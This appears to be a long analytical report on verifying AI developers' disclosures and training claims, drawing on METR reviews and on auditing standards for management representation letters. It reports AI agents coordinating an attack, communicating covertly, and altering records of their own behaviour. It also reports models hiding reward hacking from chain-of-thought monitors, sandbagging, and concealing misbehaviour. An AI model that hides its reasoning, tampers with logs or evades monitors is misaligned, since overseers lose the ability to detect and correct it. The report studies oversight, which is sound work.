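Outsiders later found another source of this kind. US Senator Richard Blumenthal (2026), in a letter to OpenAI's chief executive, cited researchers who had discovered nearly 20,000 posts on an abandoned German website. The posts came from agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's and had used the site to communicate for weeks. According to the letter, the researchers suggested that OpenAI knew about this by June. METR's estimate concerned one board during one week, so the discovery doesn't contradict it, but it would have surprised readers who thought the estimate covered all of the agents' hidden communication.

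Completeness also matters within each transcript. OpenAI told the investigators that the transcripts were unredacted, and they noticed no evidence to the contrary. But agents had altered small parts of at least 7% of the transcripts, and METR could not rule out other, undetected alterations. In October, METR argued that developers should treat the tools that record agents' behaviour as security-critical infrastructure.

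These gaps mainly affect findings that something did not happen. For example, the investigators found between three and six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none in which an agent did so. They can be confident that alerting humans was rare among the agents they studied, but less confident that it never happened, because a few agents were missing and others had incomplete transcripts. Their finding that agents coordinated the attack is much more certain, because it depends on records they had.

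### What a developer's silence reveals

Sometimes an evaluator has no second list to start from and knows only that the developer chose to show some things and not others. The economists Sanford Grossman, in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981), and Paul Milgrom, in *Good News and Bad News* (1981), studied this kind of situation and showed why buyers should often treat a seller's silence as bad news.

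Suppose every developer has evidence about its model that readers would score from 0 to 100, with all scores equally likely. A developer can publish its evidence or withhold it, but can't falsify it. If all developers stayed silent, readers would assume the average score of 50, so any developer with a score above 50 would do better by publishing. Readers would then know that the remaining developers had scores below 50 and would assume an average of 25. Developers with scores above 25 would then publish too, and so on, until only those with the worst evidence had no reason to publish, and readers would be right to assume the worst about any developer that stayed silent.

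This argument requires readers to know that the evidence exists. Ronald Dye, in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985), analysed what happens when they don't. Some companies are then silent because they have nothing to disclose, and readers can't tell them apart from companies that are withholding bad evidence.

Suppose there are 100 developers and 75 of them have evidence, but readers can't tell which. Developers whose evidence shows a score below about 33 will stay silent. There are about 25 of these, and their scores average about 17. The other 25 silent developers have no evidence, so readers expect them to average 50. Readers can't tell the two groups apart, so they assume every silent developer would score about 33, halfway between 17 and 50. A developer whose evidence shows a score of 20 therefore looks better if it says nothing.

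More generally, if a share *p* of developers have evidence, those with scores below this threshold stay silent:

*t* = 100 × (√(1 − *p*) − (1 − *p*)) / *p*

The threshold is 24 when 90% of developers have evidence and 9 when 99% do. As readers become certain that the evidence exists, the threshold falls toward zero and the outcome approaches Grossman and Milgrom's result.

A completeness test can therefore be useful even when it doesn't recover the missing records, because it shows readers that records are missing. Before the tracing test, nobody outside OpenAI could tell whether the first 285 or so transcripts were most of the relevant ones. Afterwards, the investigators could point to particular messages about the attack whose authors were missing from the set. They reported the gap on August 7, and OpenAI supplied the broader set on their next visit, eight days later. The theory would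 predict this, since continued silence would have looked worse once readers knew what was missing. But OpenAI's explanation, that the data took time to assemble, fits the same events.

Silence is harder to interpret when companies can leave an assessment silently, as they could in METR's pilot risk assessment. Commercial secrecy also makes it harder to interpret. Grossman and Milgrom assume that disclosure costs nothing, but publishing an agent's reasoning might help a competitor. OpenAI, citing intellectual property, let the investigators publish only 30 verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning, out of more than 100 in their private report. A reader shouldn't assume that the other excerpts were damaging, especially since METR paraphrased some of them and stated whether the redactions had removed anything important.

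### Objections to the terms

Many objections to the investigation concerned limits that no analysis of the supplied data could fix. Kahn asked why the outsiders had only six days on site, why OpenAI limited them to the attack on Hugging Face, and why it did not let them use the model mainly responsible. He also cited Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, who said the public would be furious if an aircraft manufacturer limited a crash investigation in this way.

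Blumenthal, relying on reporting by *The New York Times*, wrote that OpenAI had dictated the terms and allowed data from only one week. He asked whether the company had refused any of the investigators' requests. METR's published history contains part of the answer. OpenAI did not provide the broader dataset when the investigators first proposed it, but later agreed to supply most of what they wanted. The investigators could not search OpenAI's systems themselves, so they could request only data they knew or suspected existed.

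The limits on the questions were probably more serious than the limits on the data, because the agreement with OpenAI excluded questions that officials or customers need answered if they want to know whether such an incident could happen again. On July 28, the day before the agreement, METR had published a list of what it thought a thorough investigation of such an incident should answer. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that the list included which safeguards were active at the time. The agreement excluded the effectiveness of safeguards and three other subjects from METR's list: whether the incident was part of a broader pattern, whether the agents would have done something more harmful in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour.

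OpenAI's own report covered some of what the investigation left out. Forlini described it as a full account of events from before the attack until the days after it. But the investigators did not see that report before publication, and checking its claims was out of scope. Readers therefore had an outside check on roughly one week of events and had to rely on OpenAI's account for much of the rest.

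The lack of access to the model is harder to judge. OpenAI stated that it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident and that even its own researchers could not use it. That may have been a reasonable precaution with a model that had just helped hack another company. But it also meant that the investigators could not test the model on similar tasks under different conditions, so they had to infer its motives from transcripts.

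The investigators defended the arrangement, writing that OpenAI had been very forthcoming in answering questions and sharing additional data, and that the exercise set an "excellent precedent" for investigating such incidents. They also acknowledged a conflict, because METR depends on good relationships with developers and they worried that a harsh process might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future. These concerns affected their judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction, but the investigators stood by their substantive conclusions.

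This admission should make readers more cautious about the report's tone and emphasis than about its counts. Wanting to stay on good terms with OpenAI could easily affect how strongly the report criticises the company. It is less likely to have affected how many of 100 messages the search could trace, and the investigators had already told OpenAI that its earlier dataset contained only a minority of the relevant activity.

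Platformer, a technology newsletter, pointed out that OpenAI was not required to publish this much detail. Arnold and Llerena, two experts quoted by Common Dreams, thought the problem was that OpenAI's cooperation was voluntary. As far as they knew, everyone who had examined the incident had done so with OpenAI's consent, and they called for a federal body that could compel documents and testimony.

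The voluntary investigation was clearly better than none. Between the second and third visits, the investigators' dataset went from covering about 30% of the attack-related activity to over 90% of the activity on the board, and readers learned how the investigators knew this. But if outsiders can investigate only when a developer agrees, the developer also selects which incidents they see. Citing an article in *Time*, Blumenthal quoted an OpenAI employee as saying that related incidents had "been happening for a while" inside the company, and he asked OpenAI for a list of all of them. OpenAI would write that list too, so an evaluator would need reports from other sources, such as the companies whose systems the agents had entered, to test whether it was complete.

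## How much is a developer's claim about training worth?

If a model fails a test of dangerous abilities, or its chain of thought shows nothing concerning, that is reassuring only if training didn't teach the model to hide its abilities or its reasoning. Evaluators therefore have to ask developers how they trained it.

Evaluators would lose a lot if they couldn't trust the chain of thought. OpenAI says in *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) that monitoring the chain of thought can be far more effective than monitoring only a model's actions and outputs. Brodsky's *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (2026) describes research suggesting that monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue that something has gone wrong.

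A training run at Google shows how large the effect of training can be. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) reports that Google accidentally applied a penalty for reward hacking to a model's written reasoning during the run, which was small and not part of any production model. Reward hacking means getting a high grade through a shortcut instead of doing the task as intended. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent, while features of the solutions associated with hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model's reasoning did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without the penalty on reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused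 the drop in mentions during the first run.

An evaluator who only counted those words would have concluded that the model was hacking much less, when it was probably hacking more. The chain of thought was still somewhat useful, since the model mentioned nearly two-thirds of its hacks there. But an outsider who didn't know about the penalty would have had no reason to distrust the apparent improvement.

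### METR's assurance checklist

METR first used its assurance checklist when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), an automated review of GPT-5's reasoning helped METR conclude that the model was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose. That finding depended on how OpenAI had trained the model's reasoning, so METR asked about this and other assumptions. The answers made it more confident that its results were not misleading. Sato, a METR staff member, said METR had removed the checklist's specific language from the public report, but that none of its redactions affected the conclusions.

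METR published the ten assumptions in October 2025, in its review of Anthropic's pilot report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4. For each, METR asked whether Anthropic could confirm it and requested a brief explanation.

Two of the ten assumptions concern hidden abilities. Anthropic had to confirm that it had not trained or modified the model in a way that would predictably and silently reduce an ability relevant to its thresholds for autonomy or AI research. It also had to confirm that nobody had observed the model sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming, at any point in training, and that it had run monitoring that should have detected this. The second assumption covers earlier checkpoints because a model that once sandbagged openly may have learned to hide it.

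Two more claims concern the model's reasoning. A model writes its answer in small pieces of text called tokens and does some computation before each one. With enough computation per token, it could work out a plan without writing any of it down. METR asked Anthropic to confirm that the model did not do an especially large amount, and that the company had no particular reason to think the amount was enough for reasoning about complex behaviour such as sandbagging. METR also asked Anthropic to confirm that it knew of no reason for the chain of thought to look misleadingly clear or innocent. Among other things, this meant confirming that it had not directly trained the chain of thought to win human approval, or directly penalised the model for writing about deception, reward hacking or other misaligned behaviour.

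Anthropic had to confirm four assumptions about METR's access. The first two were that METR knew about any surprising features, such as a scratchpad shared by many copies of the model, and about any tools or settings needed to reach the model's full ability. The other two were that METR's access was good enough to get performance close to the best seen inside Anthropic, and that METR could read the raw chain of thought rather than a summary. Evaluators can partly check the performance claim by comparing their scores with the developer's.

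The remaining two are catch-alls: that Anthropic knew of no unusual reason for the model's test performance to be misleading, and that it had not withheld anything else essential for estimating the most the model could do.

Several of these assumptions are about what the developer knows. A company that had never investigated could truthfully say it had "no known reason" to distrust the chain of thought. The sandbagging assumption is more useful because it also requires the developer to have investigated.

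A developer's claim that it never directly penalised a model's chain of thought can also be true but misleading, because penalising the model's outputs can change its chain of thought too. The research note *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* describes an experiment in which a model was penalised for using the phrase "ground truth" in its outputs. The phrase almost disappeared from its chain of thought as well, although the model kept reading the answer from a variable called GROUND_TRUTH. If a developer had trained a model this way, an evaluator who relied on the claim could wrongly conclude that training had not affected the chain of thought.

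### How "negligible" changed

Anthropic (2025) described its *Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* as an early example of the argument it expected to need for more capable models. Opus 4 had not crossed the relevant threshold, so Anthropic's safety policy did not yet depend on the report. Anthropic made three general claims about Opus 4: it was unreliable at highly complex tasks, could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks, and was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals.

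METR began its official review on August 20, 2025, and sent Anthropic the checklist near the start. Anthropic initially answered that training had put negligible pressure on the chain of thought. After METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found evidence that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report as a result.

In the final version, Anthropic acknowledged that training had probably discouraged the models from revealing harmful information in their reasoning, and that there had been internal miscommunications. METR said its questions had helped Anthropic notice them. Redwood Research thought the underlying problem was Anthropic's unclear priorities about whether to avoid training against the chain of thought. If so, the first answer was probably an honest mistake, and it might have gone uncorrected if METR had accepted a one-word reply.

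The correction weakened Anthropic's second claim. METR objected that a model could learn not to write about misaligned goals without planning to conceal them, especially if training had put pressure on its reasoning. METR rated this a significant issue and only "mostly" agreed with the claim. It still agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was low, because Opus 4 had limited abilities and earlier models had given little cause for concern. That conclusion therefore didn't depend on the training claim, but a similar conclusion about a more capable model could.

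METR also disputed Anthropic's evidence about reward hacking. Anthropic had trained against the hacks it caught, which might have taught Opus 4 to hack more carefully. Anthropic argued that if the model had been learning to hide its hacking, mentions of it in the chain of thought should have fallen faster than hacks in the code, but both had fallen at the same rate. METR thought it was unclear why mentions should fall faster. In Google's accidental experiment a year later, mentions fell sharply while signs of hacking rose, which fits Anthropic's expectation. But Google's penalty applied directly to the reasoning, and weaker or less direct pressure might not produce the same pattern.

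METR followed up on four other subjects, with mixed results. Anthropic supplied evidence about the accuracy of its monitors and about a "deceptive AI" persona that had appeared in early snapshots of the model. It also explained how it estimated the growth in effective compute, a measure of training resources that accounts for better algorithms, but METR could not directly verify the estimates. On whistleblowing, METR received only Anthropic's statement that its policies covered the risk report and that the company had received no reports of noncompliance related to sabotage.

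METR wanted to test the checklist answers by interviewing employees who had not seen them. Anthropic agreed and asked on its internal chat for volunteers who knew the subject. METR could contact those volunteers and other employees privately. METR had interviewed one person by the time the review came out and had noticed no substantial inconsistencies.

One interview is a weak check, because each employee knows only part of how a model was trained. Suppose an employee has a 30% chance of knowing enough to contradict a particular false answer. One interview would miss the error 70% of the time, while five interviews with people who knew about different parts of training would miss it about 17% of the time. METR had also asked Anthropic to let its employees read the completed checklist so they could notice mistakes. Both checks are sensible, but an employee who has read the official answer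 is less useful as an independent witness.

Anthropic also allowed METR to talk to Apollo Research, another outside evaluator, about Apollo's tests of an early Opus 4 checkpoint. This gave METR a source outside Anthropic for at least some of the model's history.

METR could not publish Anthropic's checklist answers. Readers know about the "negligible" answer only because METR described how that answer changed. METR also acknowledged that it had to assume good faith for many of Anthropic's claims, and that its current practices would not hold up against a developer trying to game the review.

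### Honest developers can be wrong

Anthropic's later mistakes were technical, and Redwood Research describes two. The smaller one exposed the chain of thought to the training signal in less than 0.01% of samples for Opus 4.6, mostly near the end of training. The larger one was the fault that exposed about 8% of chains of thought. Anthropic said it was confined to computer use, office work and a small set of science and engineering tasks.

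A reader of Redwood's post argued that the larger fault was probably harmless because the reward on such tasks should depend only on whether the model completed them. Another reader replied that an AI grader might still mark a model down for writing that it intended to cheat. Who is right depends on how Anthropic graded those tasks. Exposing the reasoning would have changed nothing if a simple program checked the answers, but if another AI model judged the whole attempt, it could have taught the model to leave such intentions out of its reasoning.

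Redwood thought Anthropic could have found the larger fault by inspecting 100 random samples of the exact text that went to the reward function. If 8% of samples contained the chain of thought, the chance of seeing none in 100 would be 0.92^100, or about 1 in 4,000. The same inspection would have missed the smaller fault about 99% of the time. Redwood also suggested changing only the chain of thought in an attempt and checking whether the reward changed. Developers could run this test automatically on a large scale. Redwood estimated that noticing the larger fault should have taken a few hours of someone's time, and that building a process to prevent such faults should have taken a couple of weeks.

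In the same post, Redwood praised OpenAI for seemingly keeping its models' reasoning out of training. OpenAI later built a system to detect when it had accidentally included that reasoning in what it graded, and used it to scan past training runs. According to Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, the scan showed that AI graders had received the reasoning of several recent models. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI had used the affected grader on 1.5% of attempts. Redwood's praise had been reasonable given what it knew, and OpenAI staff had put real effort into avoiding the problem, but they didn't find it until they had a tool to detect it.

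A developer can also be wrong about its safeguards. Anthropic runs classifiers, programs meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. From May 2025 to April 2026, these classifiers did not run on any traffic through the platforms it used to collect human feedback. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), about 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. A setting meant only for internal use had switched off the blocking and the logging, so Anthropic lacked the records that would normally have revealed the problem.

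When Anthropic found the gap, it had Claude Sonnet 5 search every human message from the period. The search flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 came from deliberate attempts to test the safeguards. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have increased real-world risk.

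The gap still led Anthropic to reassess its February 2026 risk report, which had not considered the feedback platforms at all. In August the company raised its estimate of the risk its models had posed in February from "very low" to "low", and wrote that the discovery made "other, similar issues unknown to us" more likely. If an evaluator had asked in February whether the classifiers covered all of Anthropic's traffic, the company could easily have said yes, sincerely but incorrectly.

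Anthropic's August report gave another reason for caution about training claims. Anthropic had asked a copy of its Mythos 5 model, with access to internal documents, chat and code, to review a draft. The Next Web reports that the model criticised one section as too reassuring, because a mechanism for keeping certain data out of training had failed repeatedly and some evaluations had leaked into the training data. Anthropic called the criticism fair. A developer's own model is hardly an independent reviewer, but this one had access to internal records that outside evaluators rarely see.

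### From the checklist to a questionnaire

METR continued to ask detailed questions in March 2026, and Anthropic answered more than two dozen for METR's review of its sabotage report on Opus 4.6 (METR, 2026). By then METR was also running a larger exercise, in which it asked several developers about their most capable internal models during the same period.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes how Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought. The companies also supplied non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast the companies were progressing. METR wrote a private report for each company, the companies approved which non-public information it could disclose, and METR then wrote a public report about all four. METR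 concluded that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made it highly robust.

The companies had no right to approve the public report, which METR considered a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements. But until a company approved the use of its non-public information, it could withdraw for any reason, and METR would not announce that it had left. A company could therefore have joined, disliked a question about training and withdrawn without the public learning about it. Four companies stayed to the end, but readers don't know whether any others started.

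Letting companies leave the pilot silently probably made it easier to recruit them for an untested process, and METR got more access to non-public information than in its previous evaluations. But it also meant that the companies with the most to hide might have been missing from the final group. METR wrote that it had not designed the pilot to provide robust accountability.

Companies could also redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. METR mentioned redactions only when it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It acknowledged setting a relatively high bar for objecting to redactions, partly to protect its working relationships. It also left out some unflattering claims that it could not firmly defend and that mattered little to its assessment. METR stood by its conclusions, but readers have to trust both the companies' answers and METR's judgement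 about what was relevant.

METR supplemented companies' answers about reasoning with benchmark results. Its *Progress Report* (2026) found that the most advanced models depended on written reasoning for hard tasks, so monitoring that reasoning was likely to work. The companies supplied information about their models' architecture, which METR took to rule out long chains of hidden reasoning. METR also used four benchmarks showing how well models performed without writing out their reasoning. A model capable of long chains of hidden reasoning should still do well on hard problems under that restriction, so the claim that models lack this ability is one of the easier training claims to corroborate.

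The companies also stated that they had not intentionally trained AI reasoning to look legible. This helps to rule out a policy of making reasoning look good, but because the statement covers only intentional training, none of the accidents at Anthropic, Google or OpenAI would have made it false.

OpenAI gave METR updated answers to the key claims in the questionnaire when METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol that June. Reusing a questionnaire saves time and makes changes easier to spot. But an answer that was wrong the first time may be copied into the next evaluation, and answers that were right can become outdated. In September, Constantin (2026) reported in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that safety researchers thought OpenAI's Astra model was doing less of its reasoning in visible text. OpenAI's chief scientist and co-authors had asked developers to report this kind of change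 in a 2025 paper.

METR gave considerable weight to OpenAI's training practices in its assessment of Sol, including OpenAI's practice of not training against the chain of thought. The model cheated and concealed misbehaviour, often quite openly. METR found this openness somewhat reassuring, because it suggested that OpenAI would also have noticed worse tendencies, such as systematic attempts to gain power.

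The model wrote openly about cheating, which is some evidence for OpenAI's claim, since a model that had learned to hide all its bad intentions would not have done so. But training might have suppressed only the most alarming statements. METR noted that fewer visible problems in a future model could be a reason for more concern. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* now includes whether training may suppress evidence of worse misalignment in its proposed analysis of a developer's internal incidents.

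### How much a confirmation adds

Bayes' rule gives a way to estimate how much an evaluator should learn from a developer's answer. Suppose the evaluator of Model M is 80% confident, before asking, that the developer never trained against the chain of thought. If the claim is true, the developer will confirm it 95% of the time. The other 5% covers cases in which it is unsure or refuses to answer. What matters most is the chance that the developer would confirm the claim if it were false, which can be called *f*:

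P(true, given confirmation) = (0.80 × 0.95) / (0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × *f*)

Of 100 claims of this kind, about 80 are true, and the developer confirms 76 of those 80. If *f* is 50%, it also confirms 10 of the 20 false claims, so 76 of the 86 confirmed claims are true, or 88%. If *f* is 10%, it confirms two false claims, so 76 of 78 are true, or 97%.

| Chance that the developer confirms a false claim | Evaluator's belief after confirmation |
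|---|---|
| 100% | 79% |
| 50% | 88% |
| 10% | 97% |
| 1% | 99.7% |

These probabilities are invented, but they show why follow-up questions are valuable. If a developer's first answer confirmed half of all false claims, and a request for details then exposed four-fifths of those, the request would reduce *f* from 50% to 10%. METR's question about "negligible" pressure worked this way by making Anthropic check an answer it had already given.

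The table's top row describes a developer that always confirms false claims, either because it is lying or because it cannot notice its mistakes. Its confirmation is no evidence for the claim, and even lowers belief slightly, because a developer with a true claim sometimes hesitates to confirm it. METR admits that a developer could game its review, so *f* might be close to 100% for a dishonest developer, however many questions METR asks. Financial auditors have more leverage, because they get management's claims in a signed letter with legal consequences.

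An evaluator usually needs several claims to be true at once. If ten independent claims are each 97% likely, the chance that all ten are true is 0.97^10, or about 74%. If each is only 88% likely, that chance falls to about 28%. The drop matters less when the evaluator's conclusion doesn't depend on every claim.

Real checklist answers aren't independent, because they come from the same company and often depend on the same staff and records. With ten claims at 97%, the chance that all are true is between 70% (if no two are ever false together) and 97% (if they are always true or false together). Shared causes usually raise this chance, since errors tend to occur together. But they also mean that finding one error should make the evaluator doubt the other nine claims. Anthropic reasoned this way when it said the gap in its classifiers made similar unknown problems more likely.

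Redwood's review of OpenAI's mistake shows that a lot can depend on trust even when a developer publishes its evidence. OpenAI argued that the accidental grading had probably done little harm, because seeing the chain of thought had no easily measured effect on the graders' scores, and the models' results on a test of how easily their reasoning could be monitored stayed fairly constant. Redwood mostly agreed, and said this evidence removed about 80% of the concern it would otherwise have had about deploying the models.

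Redwood then described a scenario that OpenAI's measurements would have missed. Suppose GPT-5.4 Thinking mentioned power-seeking goals in 0.1% of the affected attempts, and the grader penalised it each time. That would be 0.1% of 1.5%, or about 1 attempt in 67,000, which is too rare to show up in OpenAI's averages. It could still be enough to teach the model to stop mentioning such goals, depending on how much training OpenAI did, which is commercially sensitive. OpenAI staff told Redwood they thought the scenario was unlikely but could not share their reasons.

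Redwood found OpenAI's argument very reasonable if it assumed that the missing information was favourable, somewhat weaker if it ignored claims without published support, and "absolutely not convincing" if it assumed that OpenAI had selected its evidence to persuade readers. An evaluator that relies on a developer's training claims should tell readers which of these assumptions it made.

Evaluators can learn more by asking how the developer checked its answer. Cryptographic proof about training data might eventually make some of these questions unnecessary, but developers can already inspect a random sample. If Model M's developer inspected 300 randomly chosen inputs to its reward function and found no chain of thought in any of them, an evaluator who trusted the developer to have sampled honestly could be 95% confident that the fault affected no more than about 1% of training.

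## How do auditors treat written representations from management?

Financial auditors also depend on information that only a company's management has. An auditor can count the stock in a warehouse, but there may be no record that a sales director promised a customer a refund or that the board plans to close a factory. Auditors therefore ask management to confirm specific matters in a signed representation letter.

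Three standards cover written representations from management. ISA 580, from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), applies to financial audits under international rules. *AS 2805*, from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), applies to audits of US public companies. The IAASB's *International Standard on Assurance Engagements (ISAE) 3000 (Revised)* (2022) covers assurance about subjects other than past financial information, such as a company's carbon emissions, so it is the closest of the three to an attestation about an AI model.

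### What management signs

Under AS 2805, the chief executive and chief financial officer normally sign the representation letter. The auditor must believe that they are responsible for the matters it covers and know about them, either directly or through their staff. Managers who joined recently still sign for every period the audit covers. The auditor can also ask for a separate statement from someone closer to the facts, such as the person who keeps the board's minutes.

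ISA 580 also makes management responsible for the representations. An early draft would have let auditors seek signatures from specialists inside the company, but some respondents objected, according to the IAASB's *Basis for Conclusions* (2008). Under the final standard, management signs the letter and may question its specialists first. The auditor can ask management to confirm in the letter that it made the necessary inquiries.

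Management provides the letter at the end of the audit because events in the last few weeks may change the accounts, and statements made at the start wouldn't cover them. AS 2805 requires management to make its statements as of the date of the auditor's report. ISA 580 requires the letter to be dated as near as practicable to the date of the report, but not after it.

ISA 580 requires management to confirm that it has fulfilled its responsibility for preparing the accounts, and that it has given the auditor the information and access it agreed to give. AS 2805 requires many more statements. For example, management must state that there are no unrecorded transactions or undisclosed side agreements, and whether it knows of any allegations of fraud from employees, former employees or short sellers. It must also state that any uncorrected errors the auditor found are too small to matter, and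 attach a summary of them. Management can limit many of its statements to material matters, meaning those large or important enough to affect a reasonable reader's judgement. It can't limit its confirmation that it has handed over all the records, or its statements about fraud by managers, in this way.

Some of the statements concern management's intentions. A company may value a bond differently if it plans to hold the bond to maturity, so the auditor asks management to confirm that it intends to do so and is able to. ISA 580 suggests testing such a statement by considering whether management has carried out its stated plans in the past, why it chose this one, and whether it has the means to follow through. An evaluator could ask the same questions about a developer's stated plan to keep a safeguard running.

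ISAE 3000 is more general because it covers many kinds of subject. The practitioner asks the responsible party to confirm that it has supplied all the relevant information it is aware of, and that it measured or evaluated the subject against the agreed criteria. For Model M, the second confirmation would be that the developer applied its own threshold for automating AI research as written.

### Necessary but never sufficient

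Under ISA 580, a representation letter from management is necessary evidence but is never enough by itself. The IAASB argued that the letter is necessary because an auditor cannot conclude that management has supplied all the relevant information without asking whether it has. Even a reliable letter doesn't reduce the other evidence the auditor has to collect. An archived version of the US standard, the PCAOB's *Management Representations*, similarly states that representations are "not a substitute" for the auditor's own procedures.

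The IAASB began revising ISA 580 in 2004, partly because it was concerned that auditors relied too much on representation letters. The old standard had told auditors to obtain a letter on important matters when they could not reasonably expect to find other evidence. Some respondents wanted to keep that approach, but the IAASB refused because it thought such cases would be extremely rare and the old wording encouraged auditors to rely on letters too much. In such cases, an auditor should instead consider whether the lack of other evidence affects the audit opinion.

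The US approach gives a letter slightly more weight in these cases. If a company plans to drop a line of business and the auditor can't find enough other evidence of the plan, the archived US text treats a written representation as evidence of management's intent. But under AS 2805, an auditor who is prevented from carrying out a procedure they consider necessary on a material matter has to qualify the opinion or decline to give one, even if management has signed a statement on the subject.

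AI evaluators usually have only the developer's word about training, a situation the IAASB considered extremely rare in auditing. METR openly assumed that OpenAI's assurances about GPT-5.1-Codex-Max were true, which makes its conclusion conditional, much like a qualified opinion. But an auditor must put a qualification in the opinion itself, while METR stated its assumption beneath a table, where a reader looking only for the conclusion could easily miss it.

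### Contradiction, doubt and refusal

An auditor who finds evidence that contradicts a representation has to investigate. Under ISA 580, the auditor tries to resolve the conflict through further procedures and, if that fails, reconsiders management's competence, integrity and diligence. The archived US text also requires the auditor to consider whether they can still rely on management's other statements.

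That last step would be useful in AI evaluation. When Anthropic corrected its answer that training had put "negligible" pressure on the chain of thought, an auditor would next have asked which other answers came from the same people or records, even if the mistake was honest.

Auditors should also assume neither that management is honest nor that it is dishonest, which is how a footnote to AS 2805 describes professional scepticism. METR, by contrast, had to assume good faith for many of Anthropic's claims in 2025. This was probably unavoidable given METR's access, but it is a weaker starting point than the auditor's.

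A company can end up without an audit opinion if its management refuses to sign the representations or the auditor seriously doubts management's integrity. An unqualified opinion means that the accounts are fair in all material respects, and a qualified one means that they are fair except for a stated problem. An auditor who disclaims an opinion declines to give one. Under AS 2805, if management refuses to sign, the auditor can't give an unqualified opinion and ordinarily disclaims or withdraws from the audit, although a qualified opinion is sometimes appropriate. ISA 580 is stricter about the two core confirmations. The auditor must disclaim if management won't give them, or if doubts about its integrity are serious enough to make them unreliable.

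Most respondents to the draft of ISA 580 opposed this automatic disclaimer. They wanted auditors to judge how serious each refusal was, and feared that a company could lose its audit opinion over one missing detail. The IAASB removed many of the details from the required confirmations but kept the disclaimer. Its main argument was that if management won't confirm that it has supplied everything, the auditor's tests can't replace that confirmation, because they start from what management supplied. Missing information could affect any part of the accounts, so the auditor can't confine the problem to one figure. The board also considered letting auditors make exceptions, but could not identify circumstances that would justify one.

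ISAE 3000 leaves more to the practitioner's judgement. The practitioner discusses the refusal with the responsible party, reassesses that party's integrity and decides how this should affect the conclusion.

The IAASB also called refusal strong evidence of unresolved problems. Whether that is true depends on how often honest companies refuse. In the earlier example, 80 of 100 claims are true, and companies confirm 95% of the true ones and half of the false ones. Only four of the 14 refusals would then concern true claims, so a refusal should lower the auditor's confidence in a claim from 80% to about 29%. But if lawyers' caution or trade secrets led companies to decline to confirm 30% of true claims, 24 of the 34 refusals would concern true claims, and the auditor's confidence should fall only to about 71%.

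A refusal to sign is probably more informative in a financial audit than it would be in AI evaluation today. Auditors keep the letter confidential and every audited company has to sign one, so an honest manager has few reasons to refuse. An honest AI developer asked to sign one for the first time would have several reasons to refuse. An evaluator could make refusals more informative by using the same wording for every developer and promising to keep the details private.

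### What gives a signature force

Since 1979, a US securities regulation, Rule 13b2-2, has prohibited a company's officers and directors from making materially false or misleading statements to its auditors. The rule also bars officers from leaving out a material fact if the omission makes their other statements misleading, a part quoted in an opinion from the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire. The ban on omissions is relevant to answers that are literally true but misleading, such as some AI developers' claims that they never directly penalised the chain of thought.

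After a series of accounting scandals, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which led the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to extend the rule. The SEC's *Improper Influence on Conduct of Audits* (2003) prohibits officers, directors and people acting under their direction from coercing, manipulating, misleading or fraudulently influencing an auditor. The prohibition applies even if the attempt fails, as long as they knew or should have known that success could make the accounts materially misleading.

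The SEC deliberately chose a standard lower than fraud. Several commenters wanted the rule to apply only to people who intended to deceive, and some warned that customers and suppliers would otherwise stop talking to auditors. The SEC replied that it had for years brought cases against people who carelessly gave auditors misleading confirmations, and that it did not intend to punish honest and reasonable mistakes. Because ignorance is a defence only if it was reasonable, the "should have known" test gives managers a reason to check their answers before giving them.

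Pressuring the auditor can also break the rule. The SEC's examples include threatening to cancel a contract, or trying to have a partner removed from the audit, because the auditor objects to the company's accounting. The rule applies from the start of negotiations over hiring the auditor and can still apply after the engagement ends, for instance while the auditor is deciding whether to withdraw an old report.

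In the New Hampshire case, prosecutors charged defendants with violating Rule 13b2-2 under a law that makes wilful breaches of securities rules a crime. In 2022, the SEC filed a civil complaint against a company's director, former chief executive and former chief financial officer. According to *SEC Brings Charges Against Director and Former Executive Officers for Allegedly Lying*, a note by the law firm WilmerHale, the complaint accused them of making false and misleading statements to the auditors about possible losses from a government investigation.

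Rule 13b2-2 applies to spoken lies as well as written ones, so the legal duty exists even without the letter. The letter adds proof of who made a statement, when, and in what words, which makes it harder for an executive to claim later that the auditor misunderstood.

A false representation can also create duties for the auditor after the audit. If an auditor learns of facts that would have changed its report, and people are still relying on that report, PCAOB rules require it to tell the company to disclose those facts. If the company refuses, the auditor notifies each board member. Unless its lawyer advises otherwise, it then tells the company, the regulators and, where practicable, the people known to be relying on the report that it should no longer be relied on.

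### Is the letter just boilerplate?

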